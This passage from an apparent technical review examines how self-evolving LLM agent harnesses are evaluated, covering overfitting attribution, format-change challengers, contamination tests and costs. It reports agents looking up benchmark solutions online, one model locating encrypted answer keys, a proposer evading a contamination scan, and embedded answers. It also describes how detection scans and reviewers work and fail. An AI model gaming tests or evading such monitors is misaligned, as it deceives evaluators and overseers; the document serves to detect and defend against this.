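On SWE-bench Verified, the harness for the small model Qwen3-4B solved 13 more of the 48 search tasks. HDA assigns 3 of them to overfitting, 3 to test-time scaling and 7 to the remainder. The disabled rule warned the agent whenever its patch added 12 or more lines or deleted 8 or more, because successful patches in the search set were usually short. A rule that was kept alerted the agent when a command had changed no files, which is useful in almost any software project.

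Two other harnesses on this benchmark contained no detected shortcut, and extra computation explained none of their gains, so HDA assigns 100% of each gain to the remainder. The harness for Qwen3.6-27B solved 4 more search tasks and the one for Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 6 more, but both did worse than the starting harness on the 50 held-out tasks.

The gain that remains after removing suspected shortcuts can include habits that suit the search tasks but don't look like shortcuts. It can also include luck, because the significance test doesn't correct for the loop picking the best of several scores. A small decline on 50 tasks may also be chance. Even if 100% of the gain remains, that is weak evidence that a harness will help elsewhere.

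#### Selecting with a validation set

Ding and colleagues also tested whether a validation set would prevent overfitting in Meta-Harness. The proposer received only each version's average score across the validation tasks. At the end, they used held-out tasks to compare the version with the best search score and the version with the best validation score.

Choosing by validation score raised the average held-out score by 8.0 points on ALFWorld and 8.5 on SWE-bench Verified, but by only 0.8 on LiveMath, and it slightly lowered the score on CREATE. It helped in 10 of 16 settings and hurt in the other 6. The weak result on LiveMath makes sense because the recurring option also appears in the validation questions.

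### Changing the format and keeping the tasks

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shortcut. A *task-specific shortcut* depends on a particular task and fails on new ones. An example is a rule that recognizes one question by its identifier and opens a known document. A *benchmark-wide shortcut* depends on something the benchmark's tasks share but the work does not require, such as the order of search results, file names or document layout. It also works on the held-out tasks because they have the same format.

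The main example is OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about US Treasury documents. Of its 246 questions, 58.1% mention a scale such as millions. In the 697 documents, 95.2% of the lines that state a unit come directly before a table. A proposer could exploit this by instructing the agent to read the line above a table whenever it needs a unit. The rule would work on held-out questions but could fail on documents that state units in a footnote. An instruction to track every number's unit is different because the calculation requires the units wherever they appear.

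To measure dependence on the format, Zhu and colleagues rerun both the starting and the evolved harness after changing it. Let $R_{\text{rel}}(H)$ be the score of harness $H$ in the released format and $R_b(H)$ its score in a changed format $b$. The gain that the change destroys is

$$\Delta_b = \left[R_{\text{rel}}(\hat{H}) - R_{\text{rel}}(H_0)\right] - \left[R_b(\hat{H}) - R_b(H_0)\right]$$

As in the score gap, any loss that both harnesses share cancels out. A positive value means the evolved harness has lost some of its advantage.

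#### How CHASE searches for a damaging change

Nobody knows in advance which features of the format a harness will exploit. The method, CHASE (Counterfactual Harness Search and Evolution), therefore sets a second agent, the *challenger*, to look for them after each harness update. On OfficeQA, a round works as follows:

1. The proposer edits the harness, using results on 49 questions.
2. The challenger studies the new harness and its records, then proposes eight changes to the format that might destroy the gain.
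3. A program discards duplicates and any change that fails one of seven validity checks. The questions, answers, document contents, tools, limits and grading must stay the same. The change must also be repeatable, must alter only what the challenger declared and must not depend on particular questions.
4. CHASE tries two of the remaining changes on another 49 questions and picks the one that destroys more of the gain.
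5. It tests that change on 24 fresh questions, with five runs each. If the change destroys at least 7.5 points, it enters a permanent archive.
6. In later rounds, the loop accepts only harnesses that lose no more than 5 points under every change in the archive.

After three rounds, CHASE picks the acceptable harness with the best score in the released format and freezes it. The researchers open the 76 sealed questions only after the harness is frozen.

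Step 5 uses fresh questions because the challenger's results can also be due to luck. In the third OfficeQA round, one change appeared to remove 10.2 points of the gain, but it removed only 4.2 on fresh questions. On FinanceBench, a benchmark of questions about company filings, an apparent loss of 4.4 points became an increase of 1.6 on fresh questions.

#### What happened on OfficeQA

The first evolved harness gained 8.2 points in the released format, but after the challenger's change it scored 5.1 points below the starting harness. The change also removed 14 points of the gain on the fresh questions, so it was added to the archive.

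The challenger had proposed putting each table's units and notes before the table, but the program only moved the text of each search result from its usual field into a new field labeled as table context, without reordering the text. The result shows that the harness was sensitive to the form of the search results. Zhu and colleagues only conjecture that it relied on the position of units, and a later test did not support this. When they also moved the units and notes, the harness's score did not change, with a 95% interval of about 4 points either way. But the new field had already eliminated the gain, so there may have been none left for the second change to remove.

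The second and third rounds exposed a weakness in the acceptance rule. In the second, CHASE rejected a candidate that gained 15.3 points in the released format and 9.2 in the changed one, because the difference of 6.1 points exceeded the limit of 5. In the third, it accepted a harness that gained 4.1 points in the released format and nothing in the changed one, although the rejected candidate had done better in both. The rule limits only how many points may be lost, regardless of how many remain, so a harness with a small gain passes more easily.

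On the sealed questions, the final CHASE harness scored 68.9% and the starting harness scored 68.0%, a difference of 2 runs out of 228. The format change did not reduce CHASE's lead over the starting harness, but it did not reduce the leads of the three competing methods either, because the starting harness lost the most points. OfficeQA therefore gives a good example of a format-dependent harness during the search, but little evidence that CHASE's final harness was more robust than the others.

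Zhu and colleagues also derive a guarantee for the gain that would remain without any shortcuts. It applies only if some combination of the archived changes removes every shortcut, which nobody can verify on a real benchmark. Even if one does, with 76 questions and two formats, the bound on the destroyed gain has a margin of about 68 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take roughly 14,000 questions.

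### A benchmark with known shortcuts

Zhu and colleagues could test CHASE more directly on Syn-Ledger, a benchmark they built with shortcuts in it. In each of its 320 tasks, the agent must find two relevant documents among twelve and combine the amounts in them. In the released version, the relevant documents usually have shorter file names, sit in shallower folders and appear earlier in the search results. Their records also tend to come earlier in the file and to be in a fixed table format. Each of these five clues points to the relevant documents seven times out of eight. In a balanced version with the same questions and records, none of the clues helps.

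The comparison includes HarnessEvolve, a loop that checks edits on several batches of tasks but never changes the format. It also includes a method that could choose harnesses by their score on the balanced version. The table gives results for 208 sealed tasks with three runs each.

| Harness | Released version | Balanced version | Gain in released version | Gain in balanced version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
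| Starting harness | 81.89% | 15.22% | | |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.59% | 18.27% | 11.70 points | 3.04 points |
| Chosen on the balanced version | 83.01% | 32.69% | 1.12 points | 17.47 points |
| CHASE | 87.18% | 38.30% | 5.29 points | 23.08 points |

HarnessEvolve scores highest when the clues are present, but CHASE leads it by 20 points (95% interval 14.7 to 25.5) after the researchers remove them. This is the strongest evidence for CHASE because the gap is large and the researchers know exactly which clues they removed.

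The table also shows why it is important to compare gains rather than scores alone. HarnessEvolve's score fell by 75 points, but the unoptimized starting harness's score fell by 67. The executor evidently relied on the clues from the start, and evolution accounts for only 8.7 points of the loss. CHASE's gain, by contrast, grew in the balanced version, but that version left far more room to improve.

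CHASE scored 5.6 points higher than the method that could see scores on the balanced version. This result is harder to explain because that method had direct access to what the experiment measures. CHASE may have searched better, but the two methods also allowed different edits. The intervals also don't account for differences between repeated searches.

### Five runs out of 105

On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult software tasks, the archived change put tags around the description of each problem and reversed the order of the fields in the tool output. HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 8.57 points to 3.81, while CHASE kept 10.48 of its 11.43 points. These percentages come from 21 sealed tasks with five runs each, so every score is a number of successes out of 105:

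| Harness | Released format | Changed format | Gain in released format | Gain in changed format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 59 | 60 | | |
| HarnessEvolve | 68 | 64 | 9 runs | 4 runs |
| CHASE | 71 | 71 | 12 runs | 11 runs |

In the new format, HarnessEvolve's advantage over the starting harness shrank by 5 runs and CHASE's shrank by 1. One run of each drop came from the starting harness doing slightly better. The two drops differ by 4 runs, which is fewer than the number of runs each task contributes.

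The raw results for each task would give the best estimate of the uncertainty, but it is large even under a favorable assumption. Suppose most tasks nearly always pass or nearly always fail, so that the variance of a single run averages 0.1 instead of 0.24, the variance of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Each score then has a standard error of 3.1 points. The destroyed gain combines four scores, so its standard error is 6.2 points. HarnessEvolve's loss of 4.8 points is less than one standard error.

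The search produced a clear sign of noise. Under the same format change, an earlier CHASE harness's advantage rose by 16 points on one set of ten tasks and fell by 16 on another ten. The change entered the archive because the second set was used for confirmation.

The comparison's design also favors CHASE. The format change entered the archive because it had hurt an earlier CHASE harness, and CHASE then selected its final harness partly by results in the new format. HarnessEvolve never encountered that format during its search, although the sealed tasks were new to both methods. A fairer test would use a format change that neither method had seen.

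Zhu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on OfficeQA by reversing the order of the columns in tables. The CHASE harness lost its entire advantage over the starting harness, although that advantage had been only 0.9 points.

A simpler alternative is to choose the format changes in advance. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) evolved written skills with three models on five benchmarks, then tested the skills on altered tasks. Some tasks had a different input format but the same goal and answer, while others included irrelevant material or required a different output format. Validation scores favored an evolved skill in 11 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, and 9 of those 11 skills also improved the average score on the altered tasks. With GPT-5.5 on OfficeQA, the gain was 6.8 points on the ordinary test and 11.3 on the altered tasks.

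So dependence on the format is avoidable, even on the benchmark where Zhu and colleagues found it. But handling a fixed set of alterations is easier than withstanding a challenger that looks for weaknesses in a particular harness.

### What each method misses

HDA and CHASE overlap less than their shared purpose suggests:

| Source of the gain | HDA | CHASE |
|---|---|---|
| LiveMath's recurring option | Measures it by disabling the rule | Misses it, because the options belong to the question |
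| Sensitivity to the form of search results | Misses it unless the harness contains a recognizable rule | Measures it by changing the form |
| More computation per task | Measures it with the matched starting harness | Misses it, because extra calls help in any format |
| A lucky choice of version | Counts it as remainder on the search set | Removes it with sealed tasks |
| A flaw in the grader | Finds it only if the harness exploits it openly | Misses it, because the grader stays the same |

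The first OfficeQA harness would have been a hard case for HDA because nothing in it looks like a shortcut. It contained advice about units and precision, a broader search query, and encouragement to stop searching once the agent had found the numbers it needed. Only the experiment with a different output format showed how fragile the gain was.

CHASE would have just as much difficulty with the ALFWorld controller. A valid format change must leave the task intact, so the microwave must still heat things and the fridge must still cool them. Changing file names or output fields would not affect the controller's recipes. The challenger might break the controller by rewording the tasks, but the validity checks on OfficeQA and Syn-Ledger forbid changes to the question.

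An evaluator could combine the two methods, since HDA works on any set of tasks. Running it on sealed tasks instead of the search set would avoid counting a lucky selection as possible improvement. The evaluator could then rerun the neutralized harness in a changed format to measure how much of the remaining gain depends on the format.

### Shortcut or useful knowledge

Both methods depend on someone's judgment of what a harness may legitimately rely on. Ding and colleagues count a rule as overfitting if it exploits a pattern specific to the benchmark instead of improving the agent's general ability to do the task. Zhu and colleagues make this judgment when they specify which parts of the format the challenger may change.

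Writing the final answer in the form the grader expects is a reasonable adaptation, whereas preferring option C because it is often correct is a shortcut. The ALFWorld recipes are harder to classify because the same 503 lines contain both useful knowledge and details specific to the simulation. In most kitchens, people heat food in a microwave and cool it in a fridge, and a household robot would benefit from knowing this. The fixed phrases that the program looks for, however, are specific to the simulation. If all 503 lines are disabled together, any gain from the useful knowledge is also counted as overfitting.

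If a reviewer accepted all the ALFWorld rules as domain knowledge, the headline result, the average share of overfitting across the 21 settings, would drop from 54% to 29%, even though no score would change.

CHASE also has doubtful cases. Zhu and colleagues say that a harness may rely on the name and position of a field in a tool's output if the deployment system guarantees them, but the archived OfficeQA change altered both. The lost gain would not matter to a company whose search tool always returns text in the same field. On FinanceBench, the archived change added a field to each search result stating an offset of minus ten lines, although the text had not moved. An agent that pays attention to such a field may simply be trusting its tools' output.

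Whether a rule counts as overfitting depends on where people will use the harness. A rule about the line above a table helps an office that only processes Treasury documents converted by the same software, but can cause errors in one that receives documents from many sources. Evaluators can make the judgment less arbitrary by describing the intended use before they see any results. They can also publish each disabled rule or changed format with its effect on the score, so that readers with a different use in mind can classify it themselves. Having two reviewers classify the same rules independently would also help, because their disagreements would show how much of the measured overfitting depends on the reviewer.

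## Tests for contamination of the held-out check

*Contamination* occurs when answers or details of the held-out check reach the executor, the proposer or the harness by any route. It can happen even when the tasks are kept out of the loop, because the executor may have been trained on the solutions or may look them up during the final test.

In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) checked nine setups from a public ranking of agents for three routes by which answers could leak: exposure in training, retrieval during the test, and the test setup itself. They could not show that any route was closed in any setup, but they confirmed leaks in only four, all from the setup itself. Open routes are therefore common, and it takes a separate test to find out whether answers came through them.

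### Solutions the model saw in training

SWE-bench Verified is the best-studied case. Its 500 bugs come from popular Python projects, and the fixes were online long before developers trained the current models.

The most direct test is to ask a model for a fix without showing it the code. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, and Gemini did so for one task when given only its identifier. Prior exposure is the only plausible explanation for a word-for-word match, provided the questioner didn't reveal the answer. GPT-5 could see the fix, so a second model checked the conversations for hints. Failure to reproduce a fix is weaker evidence that a model hasn't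 seen it, since the model may still draw on text it can't recite.

Partial recall is harder to interpret. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which models could name the file that needed fixing for up to 76% of SWE-bench tasks, against at most 53% for projects outside the benchmark. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) distinguishes two possible kinds of memory, which are memory of a particular task and its fix, and greater familiarity with some projects than with others. To separate them, Yang and colleagues matched each benchmark task with another bug fix from the same project. GPT-4.1 named the right file within three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the matched ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3 to 23 points, so the test is inconclusive. The 61% still shows how often a model can name the file for a bug outside the benchmark. The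 matched fixes were public too, so the comparison can't detect exposure that both groups share.

Some tasks are useful for detecting contamination because they unfairly require details missing from their descriptions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. One needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not ask for. The model recalled in its reasoning that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software.

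#### Rewording, renaming and newer tasks

Another approach is to change what the model might recognize while keeping the bug. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, reworded the problem descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved:

| Model | Original | Reworded description | New names | All changes |
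|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

Rewording the descriptions made little difference, so an evaluator who changed nothing else would have missed the larger drop from renaming. But memorization doesn't necessarily explain that drop. In one example, `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, a name that would mislead even a programmer who had never seen the project.

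Chen and colleagues tried to rule this out with 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.3%) both with and without the changes. It had lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and the same proportional loss here would be fewer than five tasks. If chance alone changes the result on a tenth of the tasks, the difference in tasks solved has a standard error of about three. The control supports the memory explanation but is too small to confirm it.

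Newer tasks are in principle the cleanest test for contamination, because a model can't have trained on fixes that didn't exist yet. But a lower score on them doesn't prove contamination, since the newer tasks may also be harder. That could explain GPT-5.4-mini's fall from 46.8% to 17.3%. The effect also varies between fields. *BenchChecker* (2026) notes that some security benchmarks found only limited differences in scores between tasks from before and after the models' training cutoffs.

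When a task has numerical answers, an evaluator can change the numbers to check whether a program relies on stored answers. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) alters public test suites whose expected outputs an agent could have copied into its program. For software that runs the Ethereum network, it changes account balances and limits on computation so that the correct outputs are new. A program that passes the public tests but fails the altered ones may contain stored answers, or it may handle the new values badly. Even if a program passes both, the agent may have reproduced it from memory.

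#### Comparing solutions, and tests based on order

A fix that a model remembers should resemble the published one. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, compared 204 successful fixes with the published ones and found that 44 shared no line with them. *SWE Atlas* (2026) also found too little similarity for word-for-word copying. In both cases, a model could still have remembered the cause of a bug and written its own repair. *Cross-Context Verification* has a model solve the same task several times in separate sessions and measures how much the solutions vary. Near-identical solutions suggest memory, although a bug with one obvious fix would also produce them.

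Order-based statistical tests check for exposure to a whole benchmark. The tasks in a benchmark's file are usually in an arbitrary order, so a model that never trained on the file should be no more likely to assign the highest probability to that order than to any other. The evaluator computes the probability that the model assigns to the text in its published order and in 999 random orders. If the model never trained on the file, the published order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring highest.

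This test needs the model's word-by-word probabilities, which most commercial models don't provide. It also detects contamination only if the model trained on the benchmark file in its published order. A model that learned SWE-bench fixes from the projects' own pages, which are probably the more important source of contamination, would show no preference for that order.

Contamination tests can produce false alarms. Yang and colleagues wrote a program to detect lines of the original fix in code that models reconstructed from memory. It flagged two matches for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but human reviewers rejected both.

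### Answers the agent looks up

An agent with internet access can look up a task's solution without having memorized it. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the realistic setting. The direct test is to run the same tasks with that information blocked. Jain ran this test at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and reported it in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. In the restricted runs, the agent could not see each project's later history or use the internet except to download software packages.

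| Model and benchmark | Open | Sealed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 points |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 points |

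A model that read the recorded attempts judged that 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving the fix. Those successes account for about 55 of its 87 points, but closing the leaks lowered its score by only 14 points. Opus could evidently have solved most of those tasks without retrieving the fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. One model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks it passed, and it still passed 237 of them after GitHub was blocked. Counting contaminated attempts shows how often an agent looked up answers, but it overstates the effect on the score.

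A harness can change how often a model tries to cheat. Jain found more attempts when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. A proposer could easily add such an instruction for good reasons, and part of the resulting gain would come from retrieval.

Harnesses that search more also find more leaks. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the web-search benchmark BrowseComp, 11 of its 1,266 answers came from benchmark material, according to *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*. Most of these came from ordinary leaks in papers and blog posts, but in two cases the model identified the benchmark and found the protected answers. *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys* reports that the rate of answers from benchmark material was 0.87% with several agents working together and 0.24% otherwise.

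*K2-Horizon* (2026) used a model to review all 500 successful attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by the language model it introduces. The reviewer flagged 24 attempts, across 10 of the 89 tasks, as reward hacking. In four of these, the agent had downloaded the benchmark's solution. Counting all 24 as failures lowers the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%. This 3.3-point drop is nearly half of the 7.3 points that AHE gained on the earlier version of the benchmark.

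Closing one leak may not be enough. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that after the company removed the project history from SWE-bench Pro, it found more reward hacks, some of which no change to the benchmark could prevent. An audit can also come back clean because the reviewer didn't recognize the cheating. NIST had people confirm every case of cheating that its review tool found, but acknowledges that the tool may have missed others.

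### How Evo-Bench protects its held-out score

*Evo-Bench* can't block the internet because many of its tasks require web searches. Its proposers can also see the expected answers to the visible tasks. The benchmark therefore uses separate controls for three risks.

The first control keeps protected information away from the executor. The proposer works in its own sandbox and can write only to the harness and a scratch folder. For each attempt, the executor gets a read-only copy of the harness, an empty workspace and a version of the task without answers or scoring details. It can't access the proposer's notes, the validation records, other attempts or the held-out tasks. The scoring code, task lists and round count stay outside both agents' sandboxes, so the proposer can't change them. Every validation run uses up one round, which prevents uncounted looks at the scores.

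The second control scans everything that web and command-line tools return for known signs of benchmark datasets, answer keys and evaluation files. Only content that reaches the executor counts as a violation, so a failed or blocked request carries no penalty. When the researchers confirm a violation, they record its source and set the attempt's score to zero before computing any averages. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) similarly instructs its reviewing model to judge what the agent obtained rather than where it connected.

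A scan for known patterns can miss material that a model has disguised, so as a third control, an AI reviewer based on OpenAI's Codex read the complete records of the proposer and the executor in every run. It checked whether protected information had reached the executor, whether searches had targeted benchmark material, and whether the model had tried to hide this from the scan.

The review found such evasion in the run of one of the nine proposers, MiniMax M3. The researchers scored the affected attempts as zero and recalculated the model's results, so its published score includes the correction. They did not report the number of affected attempts or the original score.

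One run per proposer is too few to show that the other eight models never do this. A model that evades the scan in 30% of its runs has a 70% chance of not evading it in any single run. *Evo-Bench* also doesn't report the reviewer's error rate, which a test on records with planted violations could have measured.

Scoring confirmed violations as zero is a reasonable deterrent, but it tends to underestimate the agent's ability, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks anyway. Undetected violations inflate the score. Rerunning the affected tasks with the leaked pages blocked would show what the harness can do without them.

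None of these controls addresses contamination from training data. The executor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, may have memorized answers from the five public benchmarks that supply the tasks, and a sandbox can't remove those answers from the model.

### Answers built into the harness

Storing answers to its search tasks won't help a harness on held-out tasks unless the two sets overlap, but storing answers to the held-out tasks makes the test worthless. Agents on the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard have had such answers. The Terminal-Bench team removed one agent whose program contained encrypted solutions, and another whose setup included the test files, which its developers called an accident. A third agent began each task by writing a file of instructions for itself, and in several attempts it put a solution from the internet into that file, so the team reset those scores to zero.

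The simplest test is to search the harness for task names, expected answers and long phrases from the tasks, as Lee and colleagues did for Meta-Harness. An exact match to an unusual answer is strong evidence of contamination, but a text search can't detect encrypted or paraphrased answers. A language model can look for rules similar in meaning to a held-out task, though it may also flag general advice that happens to fit. The evaluator can then change the task so that the old answer becomes wrong. If the agent still gives the old answer, it was probably stored in the harness or the model.

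AHE has a built-in source of contamination. Besides the loop that edits the harness, it has an "explore agent" that searches outside sources for harnesses already tuned to the benchmark. Wang and colleagues switched this agent off because other people had already fitted those harnesses to the same tasks. Splitting the tasks would not have helped, because a harness tuned on all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks has also been tuned on the 34 that Wang and colleagues held out.

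Copying a good public harness is sensible in ordinary use. It becomes a problem only when researchers count its benefit as evidence that the loop can improve harnesses. Wang and colleagues did not run AHE with the component on, so we don't know how much it would have added. Switching it off also does not remove what the proposer may have learned about public harnesses in training.

#### Near-duplicates

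Stored answers can also help when a held-out task closely resembles a search task. Yang and colleagues removed one of their 199 matched pairs because the benchmark task and its supposed control concerned the same underlying bug. *Evo-Bench* checked for duplicates and leaks between task sets when it chose the unrelated tasks used to build the benchmark. Its visible and held-out sets share no tasks, but that alone doesn't rule out closely similar ones.

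An evaluator can look for near-duplicates between the search set and the held-out set by comparing the tasks' wording, meaning and reference solutions. If the gain is large on held-out tasks that have a near-duplicate in the search set and absent on the others, the harness has probably stored specific solutions. If the gain is the same in both groups, the duplicates found don't explain it. Tasks can still share an underlying cause without sharing text, but putting all tasks from one software project on the same side of the split reduces this risk.

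### Choosing which result to publish

Researchers can also contaminate the held-out check by using its results to choose which harness to report. Suppose a team runs five complete searches, tests each final harness on the same 45 held-out tasks and publishes only the best score. If the harnesses are equally good, the published score will be 8.5 points too high on average, by the earlier calculation, even if no answers leaked and the loop received no held-out scores.

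The harness and the records of its attempts don't show whether a team chose the harness for its held-out score. Terminal-Bench now requires a full record of every successful attempt in a submission, which can expose downloaded answers but not the runs a team chose not to submit. A better test would have someone outside the team log every held-out evaluation, then score the chosen harness on a second sealed set. If the two sets are equally hard, a much lower score on the second suggests that the harness was selected for its score on the first. Even if the score falls only slightly, the team may have discarded models or benchmarks that gave poor results.

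### How contamination can hide a gain

Contamination often raises the starting harness's score too, because both harnesses use the same executor. Let $m$ be the share of held-out tasks whose answers the executor can remember or look up. On those tasks, the pass rate is $r_0$ in the starting harness and $r_1$ in the evolved one. On the other tasks, the rates are $p_0$ and $p_1$. Then

$$\text{measured gain} = m(r_1 - r_0) + (1-m)(p_1 - p_0)$$

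The second term is the real improvement, diluted by the contaminated tasks. The first can be positive, zero or negative. The table shows what can happen when $m$ is 30%:

| Situation | Contaminated tasks | Clean tasks | Measured score | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The executor remembers the answers in both harnesses | 100% → 100% | 50% → 60% | 65% → 72% | 7 points |
| The evolved harness finds more leaked answers | 50% → 100% | 50% → 50% | 50% → 65% | 15 points |
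| The evolved harness makes remembered tasks harder to recognize | 100% → 80% | 50% → 60% | 65% → 66% | 1 point |

The last case could happen if a harness replaced the original problem description with its own summary. The ten-point improvement on clean tasks would be real, but the overall score would barely change.

Wang and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation for the flat result on Terminal-Bench, that developers had already optimized the models for the benchmark in training. The starting harness would then score well on tasks where the model needs no help, and a better harness could add little. Their experiment can't test this explanation, which would require the same comparison on tasks newer than the models.

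On *Evo-Bench*, leaked answers found through web search are more likely to inflate the gain than to hide it, because the starting harness had no web-search tool. If leaked answers were as common as in Anthropic's BrowseComp test, they would affect about one of the 128 held-out BrowseComp tasks, far too few to explain the improvement in search. But the executor and harnesses differ from those in Anthropic's test, so the rate could be higher.

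Evaluators should run every contamination test on both harnesses and compare the gains. *The Recall Trap* (2026) applied this idea to a change in how a harness selects code for the prompt. If the benefit came from memorized code, it should have been larger for popular projects, which models probably saw more often in training. The correlation between benefit and popularity was only about 0.12, and the change still helped by 3.4 to 6.4 points on the less popular half. But every project in SWE-bench Verified is fairly popular, so the test can't rule out memorization that affects them all.

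Another option is to exclude tasks suspected of contamination. *SWE Atlas* notes that Anthropic screened three SWE-bench versions for signs of memorization and excluded the flagged tasks from its headline results for Claude Opus 4.7. For a harness comparison, the evaluator needs to choose the exclusions before seeing either harness's score and apply the same list to both. Otherwise, the evaluator could remove tasks that only the evolved harness solved, which would discard real improvements along with leaked answers.

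## What each point of improvement costs

A gain can hold up on held-out tasks, pass a hidden second check and every contamination test, and still not be worth its cost. An evolved harness can score higher just by trying each task several times, which doesn't require an automatic search. In the settings that Ding and colleagues analyzed, extra computation alone explained 14% of the gain on average. An evaluator therefore has to check what the gain cost and whether repeated attempts alone would have raised the score more for the same money.

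### Search, grading and running costs

*Search cost* is incurred once, before anyone uses the improved harness. It covers the proposer's tokens and all the executor's attempts on the search set, including those made with discarded harness versions. *Grading cost* covers judging those attempts. It is close to nothing for unit tests but adds up when a language model reads every answer. *Running cost* recurs with every later task that uses the harness.

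If the search makes $A$ attempts at an average price of $c$, grading each one costs $g$, and the proposer costs $C_{\text{prop}}$, the one-off bill is

$$C_{\text{search}} = C_{\text{prop}} + A\,(c + g)$$

Let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be the running cost per task in the starting and the evolved harness, $N$ the number of later tasks, and $G_{\text{held}}$ the held-out gain in percentage points. Then

$$\text{dollars per held-out point} = \frac{C_{\text{search}} + N\,(c_1 - c_0)}{G_{\text{held}}}$$

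Setting $N$ to zero gives the cost of the search alone. The final held-out evaluation also costs money, but it belongs on a separate line because it measures the harness without improving it. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) similarly divides the development cost, including rejected attempts, by the number of later tasks, then adds the running cost.

The search is often the larger part of the bill. Shang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MESH-Harness*, compared their own loop with Meta-Harness, giving each 40 candidate evaluations per benchmark. Across four benchmarks their loop cost $167, of which running the finished harnesses on the test tasks accounted for only $2. Subtracting the test cost from the total and dividing by the gain over the best existing harness in the comparison gives these prices:

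| Benchmark | Meta-Harness: search cost | Held-out gain | Per point | MESH-Harness: search cost | Held-out gain | Per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text tasks in law, chemistry and medicine | $63 | 0.6 | $100 | $51 | 6.3 | $8 |
| Mathematics | $58 | 3.8 | $15 | $47 | 10.8 | $4 |
| Programming | $37 | 4.0 | $9 | $34 | 6.0 | $6 |
| Simulated science experiments | $34 | −2.4 | no gain | $32 | 2.6 | $12 |

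The two loops spent similar amounts, so nearly all of the difference in cost per point comes from the gains. When the gain is small, a small error in measuring it can change the cost per point a lot. If the true gain on the text tasks were 2 points instead of 0.6, each point would cost about $30, and if it were zero, no cost per point would be meaningful. A cost per point therefore needs a confidence interval that reflects the uncertainty in the gain.

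### When a search pays for itself

Suppose the alternative to an evolved harness is to run the starting harness $k$ times on every task and pay $s$ to choose among the answers. That needs no search, but the extra attempts cost money on every task. Over $N$ tasks the totals are equal when

$$C_{\text{search}} + N c_1 = N\,(k c_0 + s)$$

so the search becomes cheaper after

$$N^{*} = \frac{C_{\text{search}}}{k c_0 + s - c_1}$$

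tasks. Say a search costs $300, an attempt costs $1 in either harness, and the alternative is three attempts plus 20 cents for a model to pick the best. The search then pays for itself after about 136 tasks. If the evolved harness gets its gain by making three attempts of its own, $c_1$ rises to $3 and the number rises to 1,500. Above $3.20 per task, the search never pays.

This assumes that both options solve the same share of tasks. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, dropped that assumption by comparing the cost per correct answer. If the success rate goes from $p_0$ to $p_1$, and both the old and the new agent make one attempt, the break-even point becomes

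$$N^{*} = \frac{C_{\text{search}}}{\dfrac{p_1}{p_0}\,c_0 - c_1}$$

A model wrote new agent programs for four question-answering datasets. The search recovered its cost after about 15,000 questions on two of them, and never did on the other two. One of those two was a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, where the cheapest search method produced the largest accuracy gain of the four, from 38.4% to 51.8%. But raising accuracy by about a third is worth nothing by this measure if the cost per question rises by a third or more, as it evidently did.

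Improving a harness doesn't have to raise its running cost. With GPT-5.4 as executor, the loop in *HarnessFlow* raised the average score on three benchmarks from 74.2% to 83.6% while the cost per task fell from 23 cents to 21. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, the cost per task fell from 38 cents to 25. These figures exclude the search, which *HarnessFlow* describes as a one-time cost to spread over later use. With the paper's standard settings, the loop evaluates 16 harnesses five times each on 105 AppWorld tasks, or 8,400 attempts. At 25 to 38 cents each, these attempts cost between $2,100 and $3,200. Saving 13 cents per task would recover that after roughly 16,000 to 25,000 tasks, not counting the proposer's tokens or the value of the extra tasks solved.

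The search in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) makes up for its token use much faster. The starting harness solved 2 of 40 held-out software bugs at 115,000 tokens per task. With three attempts per task and a model ranking the results, it used more than twice as many tokens and still solved 2. An evolved harness solved 16 at 47,000 tokens per task. Shah and Kathrotia calculate that these savings offset the tokens used in the search's 100 attempts in fewer than 100 later tasks.

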